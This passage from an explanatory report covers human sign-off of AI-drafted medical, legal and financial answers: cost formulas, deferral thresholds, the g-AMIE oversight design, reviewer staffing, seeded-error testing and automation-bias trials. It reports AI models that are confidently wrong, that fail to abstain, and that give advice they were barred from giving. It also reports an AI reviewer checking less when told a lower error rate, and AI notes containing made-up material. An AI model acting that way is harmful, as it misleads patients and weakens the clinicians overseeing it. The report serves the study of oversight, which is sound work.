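The formula includes only the harm an audit averts for that one client. At a loss of $2,000 per error, an average audit averts about $1 of harm and costs $8, so by this measure auditing would not be worth the cost. But the main reason to audit is to prevent future errors. Suppose auditors read 1,000 of 10,000 answers for $8,000 and recognise one or two faults. If this leads to a repair that halves the error rate, the next 10,000 answers will contain 25 fewer errors, worth $50,000. Corrections made at sign-off can lead to the same repair.

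The calculation above also leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer flags a sound draft. Rewriting that draft takes time and can introduce new mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes both false alarms and missed errors in its version of the decision, which makes review less attractive when the reviewer is unreliable.

One error repeated in ten answers can be worse than ten unrelated errors, although the arithmetic counts them as equally bad. If the model misreads one line of a dosing table, it will give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks, and a reviewer who does not know the right dose will miss it every time. PDPC points out that a widely used stock-recommendation tool could move the whole market by sending its users the same way at once.

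The clinic pays for reviews, but the patient suffers most of the harm from errors. Suppose an error costs patients $20,000 on average, but the clinic expects to compensate only one patient in ten. The clinic's expected loss is then $2,000, and if it uses that figure in the formula, it will skip a review that is well worth having. *H* should therefore be the loss to the patient or client. Even then, measuring the loss in money can understate the harm to people with low incomes.

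An organisation may therefore want fixed limits alongside the formula. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes that teams deploying AI tools in high-stakes work such as criminal justice release a system only if it reaches a minimum score on every criterion as well as on average. Under this rule, a medical chatbot's high score for politeness couldn't make up for a failing score on dosing advice.

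### Holding only some answers

If every answer carried the same risk, the best policy under the formula would be to review all of them or none. Manufacturers have long known this result from the statistician W. E. Deming, and Papadakis tested Deming's criterion for inspecting parts on factory examples. The criterion applies only if the process is stable, with no batches made while it is out of control. But a language model's error rate can jump when the supplier updates the model or clients begin asking about something new.

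*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found similar behaviour in an AI model that reviewed another model's drafts. Given the costs in its instructions, checking every line was worthwhile once the error rate passed 4.5%. In almost every trial, the model checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two near that rate.

Answers carry very different risks, so an organisation can save most of the cost of sign-off by holding only some of them for it. The crudest way to choose them is by topic. A clinic might hold any answer that mentions a dose, a pregnancy or a child, and release every answer about opening hours. Topic rules are easy to explain and to check afterwards, but they miss dangerous questions that are worded harmlessly.

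Another way is to hold the answers the model is least certain about. The software can request a percentage from the model, read the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or generate several answers and count how many agree. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the basic rule for pattern-recognition programs, which is that a program should decline to decide when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the cost of declining. The break-even error rates in the table above are thresholds of this kind. If an error costs $2,000, the clinic should hold any answer with more than a 1.4% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $20,000, the threshold falls to 0.14%.

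Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case that a person takes over. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel argued that this is a mistake when the person is better at some cases than others. If a program is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment but the doctor is even worse, the program should decide despite its uncertainty. Under their alternative, *learning to defer*, a system learns to hand over the cases in which the person is likely to do better. This can also affect fairness. If the doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased program should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

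An organisation with limited reviewers should rank answers by how much harm a review is expected to prevent. Suppose a draft about parking has a 20% chance of being wrong, at a cost of $20, and a draft about a drug dose has a 1% chance of being wrong, at a cost of $20,000. If reviewers catch 35% of errors, reviewing the parking draft prevents an expected $1.40 of harm and reviewing the dose draft prevents $70, but a rule based on uncertainty alone would hold the parking draft for review first.

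The threshold should also change with the length of the review queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) showed that the best policy accounts for how much each held question delays later ones. It also showed how a system can release too many answers. The system gets no feedback on the answers it releases, so a few lucky results can make it overestimate its accuracy on a whole class of answers and stop sending the cases that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate and relaxes it as reviews come in. A simpler precaution is to audit a random sample of the released answers.

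The organisation can also use a separate classifier to decide which answers to hold, such as the Stanford check on patient messages or another LLM judge. Komarla and Szymanski suggest comparing the judge's scores with those of human reviewers on each criterion, and relying on the judge only for criteria where the two are close. The types of error a classifier misses matter more than its average performance. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI checks on American food-assistance payments and found that even a detector that caught every error it was built to find missed other types. Ordinary review of unflagged cases could still find some of those.

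Holding back an answer may also change how reviewers handle the case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld doubtful AI diagnoses and told clinicians that the AI had abstained. The clinicians made fewer errors from following bad suggestions but left more patients without treatment they needed. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong, so a held draft should reach the reviewer with the reason for the hold.

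### Why confident errors pass through

A confidence threshold can only stop errors in answers where the model's confidence is low. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the error rate was 7.3% across 1,218 answers, and holding back the least confident fifth lowered it to 2.6% among the rest. That fifth contained about 64 of the 89 errors, and the other 25 were in answers that weren't held. A reviewer who catches 35% of the errors they read would stop about 22 of the 64, compared with 31 of the 89 if they read every answer. Reviewing only the held answers therefore keeps most of the benefit with a fifth of the reading, but it catches only 25% of all errors.

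Other models give much less useful warnings. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested several older models on 500 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o got about 22% wrong, and on 18% it was both wrong and highly confident, so holding low-confidence answers for sign-off would have stopped only about a sixth of its errors. GPT-5 got 17% wrong, but was both wrong and highly confident on only 3.4%. But when the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) reports that in earlier audits of models that read brain scans, the average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

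*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much review work citations and stated confidence save in financial document tasks. When a tool stated no confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of its output, so they had to check all of it to keep errors below 1%. When tools cited their sources and stated their confidence, reviewers had to check only 49%, and errors stayed below 1% on new cases in 17 of 20 set-ups. But in summaries of real filings, a correct claim received a higher confidence score than a wrong one only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A firm therefore has to test the confidence scores on its own questions before it relies on a threshold.

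Letting the model decide which answers need sign-off is no easier. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three recent models that could diagnose a simulated patient, ask for another fact or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of 200 situations, the models did not all choose the same option. For one model, Qwen, having these three options instead of only diagnosing or abstaining prevented 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but also 43 of its 105 correct ones. Its overall rate of wrong diagnoses did not fall significantly.

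### Three cases

The losses and rates in these cases are again invented, to show how the method works.

**A drug dose.** A patient with arthritis asks how often to take her methotrexate, a drug for weekly use. The draft answer tells her to take it daily, an error that can kill. She may start tonight, so a weekly audit would come too late and *r* is close to zero. If the average error costs $200,000 and the other figures stay as before, sign-off prevents $350 of harm per answer for $9.20. It would pay for itself even if only one answer in 7,600 were faulty. The clinic would need about 23,000 graded answers with no faults to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was lower than that. The clinic should hold every answer about dosing for sign-off, regardless of the model's confidence, and show the reviewer the prescription. Someone who has already taken too much should get emergency instructions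 at once, without waiting for sign-off.

**A tenancy deadline.** A tenant facing eviction asks how long she has to answer the court papers. The AI's draft says 20 days, the period for an ordinary claim, but she has only 5. If the average error costs $15,000, 2% of answers are wrong and sign-off catches 60% of errors, sign-off prevents $180 of harm per answer. Assume that a day's wait costs $20, because it uses up a fifth of her time. Sign-off then costs about $27 more per answer than a weekly audit of 10% of answers, which would come too late, so sign-off is clearly better. If a lawyer instead reads every released answer the next morning and can still avert 90% of the loss, sign-off gains only $18 for a $20 wait, and the next-morning check is marginally better. If the lawyer can approve drafts within the hour, the wait costs much less and sign-off is again the better choice. Either way, the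 lawyer needs to see the court papers, because the question alone may not show which deadline applies.

Suppose a man of 58 asks whether to exchange a guaranteed pension for a lump sum to invest. He usually can't reverse the transfer, and the loss may not show for decades, so the firm cannot wait for outcomes to reveal bad advice. Assume that an error costs $100,000, the error rate is 5%, a proper review costs $600, and a few days' delay costs him $10. Assume also that catching an error after release averts half the loss, because transfers take weeks. Sign-off then costs $550 more per case than releasing the answers and auditing 10% of them. An adviser who catches half the errors prevents about $2,400 more harm per case than the audits would, but one who catches a tenth prevents only $475 more, which is less than the added cost. An adviser who sees only the draft may well catch that few,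 since the decisive fact could be an illness or a debt that the client never mentioned. The firm should therefore have the adviser talk to the client before approving anything. It also needs audits across many clients, because a slight bias towards recommending transfers could pass every individual review.

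## How to run a sign-off step

An organisation that holds back drafts for review must choose and train the reviewers, decide what they see, require a decision on each draft, record that decision with a reason, and measure how many errors the reviewers catch. One of the most detailed published designs is Google's g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE". g-AMIE has to leave it to a physician to present possible diagnoses to patients, which AMIE did itself in the Boston urgent-care study.

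### How g-AMIE prepares a case

g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but may not give individualised medical advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, define such advice as a diagnosis drawn from the patient's own symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation of treatment, tests or referrals tailored to that patient.

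The interview has three phases. A language model first asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart, and updates the list after each reply without showing it to the patient. Finally, it summarises what it has learned, asks the patient to correct or add anything, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

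Patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them. A second model, the guardrail agent, therefore screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, making up to three attempts per reply. When an actor playing a patient with stomach pain asked whether it could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would assess her case.

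After the chat, a third model writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements (objective), the likely diagnoses with reasons (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician can review all this hours later, because the patient is no longer waiting in the chat.

The interview can also reveal facts missing from the patient's first message. The patient with stomach pain mentioned only in the last phase that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of bleeding.

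### Choosing and training reviewers

Google recruited 20 primary care physicians to oversee g-AMIE, all with more than five years' experience and a record of supervising others. Experience makes reviewers less likely to accept wrong advice, but it doesn't remove the risk. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. An organisation should therefore test potential reviewers on faulty drafts as well as considering their seniority.

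General AI training is not enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound suggestions.

More specific training may work better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them. For the patient on verapamil, the useful check is to look up verapamil and Paxlovid together, not just to read the draft and ask whether it sounds right.

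Reviewers also need to know the model's real error rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer could look up figures to check a draft. It made about seven fewer look-ups per draft when its instructions put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%. People may respond less mechanically, but it's a bad idea to start a training session with a vendor's claims of high accuracy, because they could lead reviewers to check less.

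Before the service opens, reviewers should all judge the same set of drafts separately and then discuss where they differed. Without some agreement on what counts as an error, a patient's protection depends on which reviewer is on shift. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) took the first of these steps by having ten clinicians rate the same 50 AI errors to measure how far they agreed.

### What the reviewer sees

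Google asked ten outpatient physicians to sketch a screen for overseeing the AI. All ten wanted the SOAP format and access to the full conversation. The resulting "clinician cockpit" shows the transcript on the left, the four parts of the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit every part of the note and the draft message, but not the transcript or a standard alternative message asking the patient to come for a follow-up.

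The physician needs the transcript because the note can be wrong. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of the note, then ranked gallbladder inflammation as less likely because that symptom was missing. The reasoning would have seemed sound to a physician who read only the note.

Highlighting the source of each claim saves the reviewer from searching a long transcript. Omissions are harder to check because there is no claim to click on. *CARE* (2026) describes software that flags source sentences missing from an AI summary. In a small test, three clinicians themselves highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences. Some flags may not have deserved attention, but the study's main measure counted every flagged omission as covered, whether or not the clinician had noticed it. A clinic should count the errors that reviewers correct rather than the warnings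 they are shown.

A sign-off step can also show reviewers how doubtful each draft is. In a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In a real clinic, far fewer than half the drafts would be seriously wrong, so a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms and reviewers might learn to ignore them.

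A stricter design requires reviewers to record their own answer before they see the draft, so that the draft cannot anchor their judgement. The evidence for this design is weaker than its popularity suggests. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 clinicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups scored higher than the 75% that clinicians averaged with conventional resources. The AI-first group scored about nine points higher than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps.

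But the AI in that trial scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, and nobody had planted errors in its answers. The trial therefore barely tested judging first in the cases it is meant for, when the model is wrong. Judging first seems worth the time for short, dangerous questions like the one about verapamil, where the reviewer can type "do not combine" before opening the draft.

The software must then hide the reviewer's answer from the model until the model has written its draft. Everett and colleagues had instructed their AI to analyse each case independently, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis leaned towards what the clinician had entered. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this kind of influence can make AI recommendations better or worse.

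### Automatic checks ahead of the reviewer

The Stanford check on patient messages, called Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking, runs before the clinician opens the draft and draws on similar past messages. It searches the archive for the same physician, department and specialty, then ranks the earlier questions by how close they are in meaning to the new one. A physician inspected 56 of these searches and judged the examples helpful in about 86%.

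Chen and colleagues compared the check with a version that had no past examples. A physician labelled the errors in 100 drafts, chosen to include a balance of drafts the software had flagged and drafts it had not.

| Result on 100 drafts | Without past examples | With past examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same set of error codes as the physician | 33% | 50% |
| Share of the physician's error labels found | 29% | 58% |
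| Share of the check's labels that matched the physician's | 23% | 44% |
| F1, which combines the two rows above | 0.256 | 0.500 |

Past examples help, but the better version still missed about two in five of the physician's labels, and more than half of the labels it gave were wrong. It was also weakest on errors of clinical reasoning, which matter most. The physician found these in 54 drafts and the check in 36, while the check found twice as many communication errors as the physician did. A clinic can use such a tool to warn reviewers and to put the worrying drafts first, but it should not release a draft unread just because the tool flagged nothing.

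Chen and colleagues also ran the check on 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used only 132. The used drafts averaged fewer errors (0.27 against 0.69), but a few subtle omissions, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common among them. That difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the used drafts, so it is only weak evidence of what clinicians overlook.

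Better automatic checks can leave human reviewers less skilled. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that cuts back on practice as its checking software improves. In simulations with the best software, the organisation detected 99.3% of errors while the software worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed. With the weakest software, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. The closest real-world evidence the paper cites is from colonoscopy, where doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Reviewers should therefore check some drafts with the software's warnings switched off.

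### The decision and the record

The reviewer should approve, edit or reject each draft, or ask for more information. The cockpit only let reviewers send the message (edited or not) or request a follow-up consultation. In interviews afterwards, physicians told Google they wanted to call the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care directly. If a reviewer has no quick way to resolve a small doubt, sending the message becomes the easy choice. For the same reason, the software should never release a draft automatically when a deadline passes.

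The record should include the original draft, the text the client received, the model version, the reviewer's name, the decision and the reason for it, and when the reviewer opened and closed the case. Google had its physicians rate the clinical significance of their edits, which distinguishes a corrected dose from a shorter greeting. A list of reasons has to be short enough to use, so the five broad headings of the Stanford scheme (clinical reasoning, communication, accessibility, bias and privacy) would suit a busy reviewer better than its 59 codes.

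Somebody then has to act on the reasons. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, treats changes to the AI's responses and alert thresholds as evidence that review is working. It calls oversight without such changes "monitoring without learning".

### What the g-AMIE trial found

Vedadi and colleagues tested the whole arrangement in a randomised simulation with 60 scenarios. Trained actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants (ten of each), who often treat patients under a doctor's supervision. Like g-AMIE, both human groups were barred from giving advice, and they wrote the same kinds of notes and messages. The overseeing physicians did not know who had done the interview, and a separate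 panel of 19 physicians graded the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Top diagnosis correct (automatic grading) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
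| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

Overseeing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study, but this saving is uncertain because the figures come from two separate studies. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found no time saving. Its three physicians rated the AI's drafts in 24 cases as about as good as their own, but review took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

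Sign-off did little to improve g-AMIE's work. In 93% of scenarios the physicians' edits did not improve the diagnosis, and in 22% they made it worse. The panel judged that the physicians had not edited 43% of the patient messages appropriately. However, the physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the physicians and the panel may have had different readers in mind, such as insurers or other clinicians, and that good drafts have more room to get worse than better.

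But a fault that occurs once in 100 cases is more likely than not to be absent from 60 scenarios, so the trial could not measure how well physicians stop rare and dangerous errors.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports a smaller study with more favourable results. Nine primary care physicians followed guidelines more closely after reviewing an AI's recommendations, and made very few harmful changes. One rightly refused to start a thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. But these physicians were using the AI to improve their own plans, while g-AMIE's overseers were trying to improve the AI's. The two results are compatible if the AI's plans were better than the physicians' to begin with.

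Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the table as a contest between AI and clinicians. None of the human participants had trained for this workflow, and the ban prevented physicians from forming and discussing a diagnosis as they asked questions, as they normally would. In Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (2025), Stutz and Harris say that the trial probably underestimates clinicians significantly and that the overseers found the work mentally demanding. The trial also used actors as patients and took place entirely by text. Google has since tested AMIE by video with simulated patients, in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026).

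### How many reviewers it takes

If a service produces 10,000 drafts a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 333 hours a day, which requires 48 people working seven hours each.

| Drafts a day | Minutes per draft | Reviewer-hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 333 | 48 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 667 | 96 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 333 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 833 | 120 |
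| 10,000 | 10 | 1,667 | 239 |

The last two rows use the estimate in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) that reviewing a letter to an insurer takes five to ten minutes, compared with 20 to 30 minutes to write one.

If volume doubles and the staff stays at 48, reviewers have one minute per draft instead of two. Suppose (these rates are invented) that they catch 40% of errors in two minutes and 25% in one, and that 1% of drafts are faulty. The number of faulty answers reaching clients would then rise from 60 to 150 a day, a two-and-a-half-fold increase from a doubling of volume. AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workloads also make automation bias worse.

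Even 48 reviewers are too few, since they would be busy 99% of the time. Bartolucci and Vivo's queue formula gives waits about 30 times as long as with 60 reviewers, who would be busy 80% of the time. More reviewers are needed to cover holidays and illness.

Limiting the queue protects the time reviewers have for each draft. When the queue is full, the service stops taking new questions or sends people to a phone line, so reviewers have no reason to speed up. Some clients get no answer from the service that day, which is a real but visible drawback. BMJ (2026) criticises clinician approval more broadly for assuming that people already at the limits of their time and attention can reliably catch a complex system's errors.

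A sign-off step can also limit the length of each review session. The European Union lets airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session. Minimum reading times, which lock the approve button for a while, prevent instant approvals but can't make anyone read. The lock should be shorter for shorter drafts, so that reviewers don't waste time waiting to approve a two-line reply.

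Two independent reviewers catch more errors than one. If each catches 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 64%, but false alarms rise from 5% to almost 10% and the number of reviewers needed doubles from 48 to 96. In practice the gain is smaller, because both reviewers tend to miss a mistake that is fluently written. Double reading is established in radiology, and Nolla Health uses two-physician review in its Utah pilot. Double-reading only a random tenth of the drafts would add about five reviewers here instead of 48. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision.

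The choice of model affects staffing too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 items a day and two minutes per review, the first system would need 19 reviewers and the second 15.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

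Real faults are too rare, and too often undiscovered, to show how well a particular reviewer is doing. Airports solved a similar problem by projecting images of fake weapons and bombs onto 1% to 4% of the bags that screeners inspect. The system records whether the screener noticed, shows them the result at once, and has them inspect the bag again without the fake image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that undercover testers tried to carry through security. This is encouraging because screeners at another airport had found about a third of such test images unrealistic.

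A clinic can do the same by planting known errors in drafts, such as a missed drug interaction or an omitted instruction to go to hospital. The software must block these drafts from release whatever the reviewer decides, and then show the reviewer the real draft. The errors should resemble those that auditors have found in the clinic's own answers, since a reviewer who catches wrong doses may still miss omissions.

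Buser and colleagues found that about 100 sufficiently hard tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is enough for a first indication. For decisions about someone's job or retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which by their formula takes about 170 tests, and ideally more than 0.9, which takes about 390. Each of the 48 reviewers reads about 208 drafts a day, so reaching 100 tests would take about 48 working days if 1% of the drafts were seeded tests, or 16 if 3% were.

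The catch rate alone would reward a reviewer who rejected everything, so the clinic also has to count false alarms on drafts it knows to be sound. Gan and Gan combine the two in a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with 5% false alarms has a d′ of 1.64. A reviewer who catches 80% with 30% false alarms has a d′ of 1.37. The second reviewer catches more errors by objecting more readily, but is no better at telling good drafts from bad. With 100 faulty and 100 sound drafts, the first score has a standard error of about 0.25, which is too large to rank these two reviewers with confidence.

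### Signs of a failing step

An approval rate close to 100% is the most obvious warning that reviewers aren't checking the drafts, but excellent drafts would produce one too. Deliberately planting errors in some drafts distinguishes the two cases. If reviewers approve nearly all the planted errors, they have stopped checking.

Decision times show more clearly whether reviewers are reading the drafts. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 200-word draft takes 50 seconds to read, not counting time spent checking the patient's record. A reviewer who regularly approves such drafts in eight seconds cannot be reading them. The clinic should look at each reviewer's times separately and by hour of the day, because an average can hide a rush at the end of a shift.

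The content of the edits also matters. In the g-AMIE trial, many edits only shortened the text, but the overseers also saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan in half the scenarios. If a clinic's reviewers change greetings and soften sentences while a second reader keeps finding missed drug interactions, the reviewers are editing the wording without adequately checking the medical advice. The first remedy to try is giving each reviewer fewer drafts. The clinic can then seed errors again to see whether the catch rate recovers. Until it does, the clinic should stop using the model for questions where a missed error could injure someone.

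## Medical advice: which errors clinicians catch before sending

A simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 provides the most direct measurement of clinicians' catch rate. Twenty primary care physicians from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, the average physician missed two-thirds of them.

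### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

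Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A clinic that treats edits as proof of review would have counted those replies as reviewed.

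Nearly all of the physicians sent a patient incorrect information, yet in a survey afterwards, 19 called the drafts helpful, 18 called them trustworthy, 15 called them safe to use and 14 called them accurate.

Physicians caught about one-third of the errors, close to the 35% assumed in the earlier cost examples, but the study was small and artificial. The result rests on 80 chances to catch an error and on four errors that the researchers chose. A set with more wrong doses and fewer missed diagnoses might have given a different rate. The patients were fictitious, so nobody was in danger and the physicians had no prior knowledge of them. More than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, a far higher share than a clinic should tolerate. Every physician worked from drafts, so it is unknown how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis without one.

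People have worried about such drafts since the first models that could write them. In a 2024 study covered by TechTarget, researchers compared messages that GPT-4 and six radiation oncologists wrote in response to 100 hypothetical patient questions. Bitterman, one of the researchers, said the team was concerned about the risks of building such models into messaging systems. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

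### Notes and replies in real clinics

Catch rates are harder to measure in a working clinic. The University of California, Davis, measured the quality of AI drafts instead. In July and August 2024, 31 of its physicians tried an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note for the patient's record. They graded 356 of the 7,545 notes and found 94.7% of those free of serious errors, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026).

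The other 19 notes each contained at least one error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. These errors included an instruction to start aspirin that the physician had never given, a wrong dose, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Across all severities, omissions were the most common error, affecting 18% of the notes. Material that the software had made up affected 11.5%.

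The vendor could supply editing records for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of those (14.9%) unedited. Many of the 143 may have needed no changes, since about two-thirds of the graded notes received a perfect score. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the graded sample, about eight of the 143 would have gone into the record with a serious error. The variation between physicians is more worrying, because one changed 2% of the words on average and another changed 69%, and the quality of the drafts is unlikely to explain that gap.

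The 94.7% figure may also be too high. The physicians were volunteers who graded drafts about their own visits, usually a few hours later, and any errors they missed were not counted. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare the notes with transcripts of the visits.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) gathered 146,000 exchanges in which a patient wrote to a primary care clinic and a clinician replied. They used most of these to train models and scored the models' drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. The score depended on how much text a clinician would have to add and delete to turn a draft into the reply an expert had written.

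On one set of 300 real messages, three small models without special training covered about 26% of the content of the experts' replies, and only 7% of what the models wrote matched anything in those replies. Much of the mismatch may not be error, since two good doctors can answer the same message quite differently. But the drafts seldom asked the patient the questions a clinician would have asked, which matters for safety.

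Dartmouth's own account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she felt constantly nauseated. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The draft may not have contained any false statements, so a reviewer who checked only for those could have approved it.

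Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. A clinic that adopts drafts to save time therefore has a reason to welcome light editing, even when physicians edit little because they have stopped checking.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion by planting one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. These physicians, also mentioned in the account of reviewer training, had 20 hours of AI training. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six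 cases.

The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the misled group scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given unaltered advice also ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the misled group.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice on physicians who read it, because half of the misled group's cases came with sound advice and only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If scores on the cases with sound advice were unaffected, the loss averaged about 28 points on the cases with flawed advice.

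A later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave both groups the same faulty advice and warned only one, so it measures the effect of the warning. The two trials show that bad advice is worse than good advice, but neither had a group that worked without AI, so they don't show that the physicians would have done better with no advice.

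Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did record unaided answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw the answer and cited sources given by CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could then change their own answer. The study was not randomised, and the wrong advice consisted of the model's own mistakes.

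With CORA's help, physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, whether the physician kept the right answer depended heavily on CORA's citations. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one seemed to.

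The numbers are small, and questions on which a source appears to back the wrong answer may just be harder. Even so, the result is a reason for caution at any clinic that adds citations to its drafts to speed up review. Citations also made physicians far more willing to accept correct advice (77% with them, 34% without), so removing them would have a drawback too. Including errors with convincing citations when testing reviewers would be more useful.

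### Why errors pass

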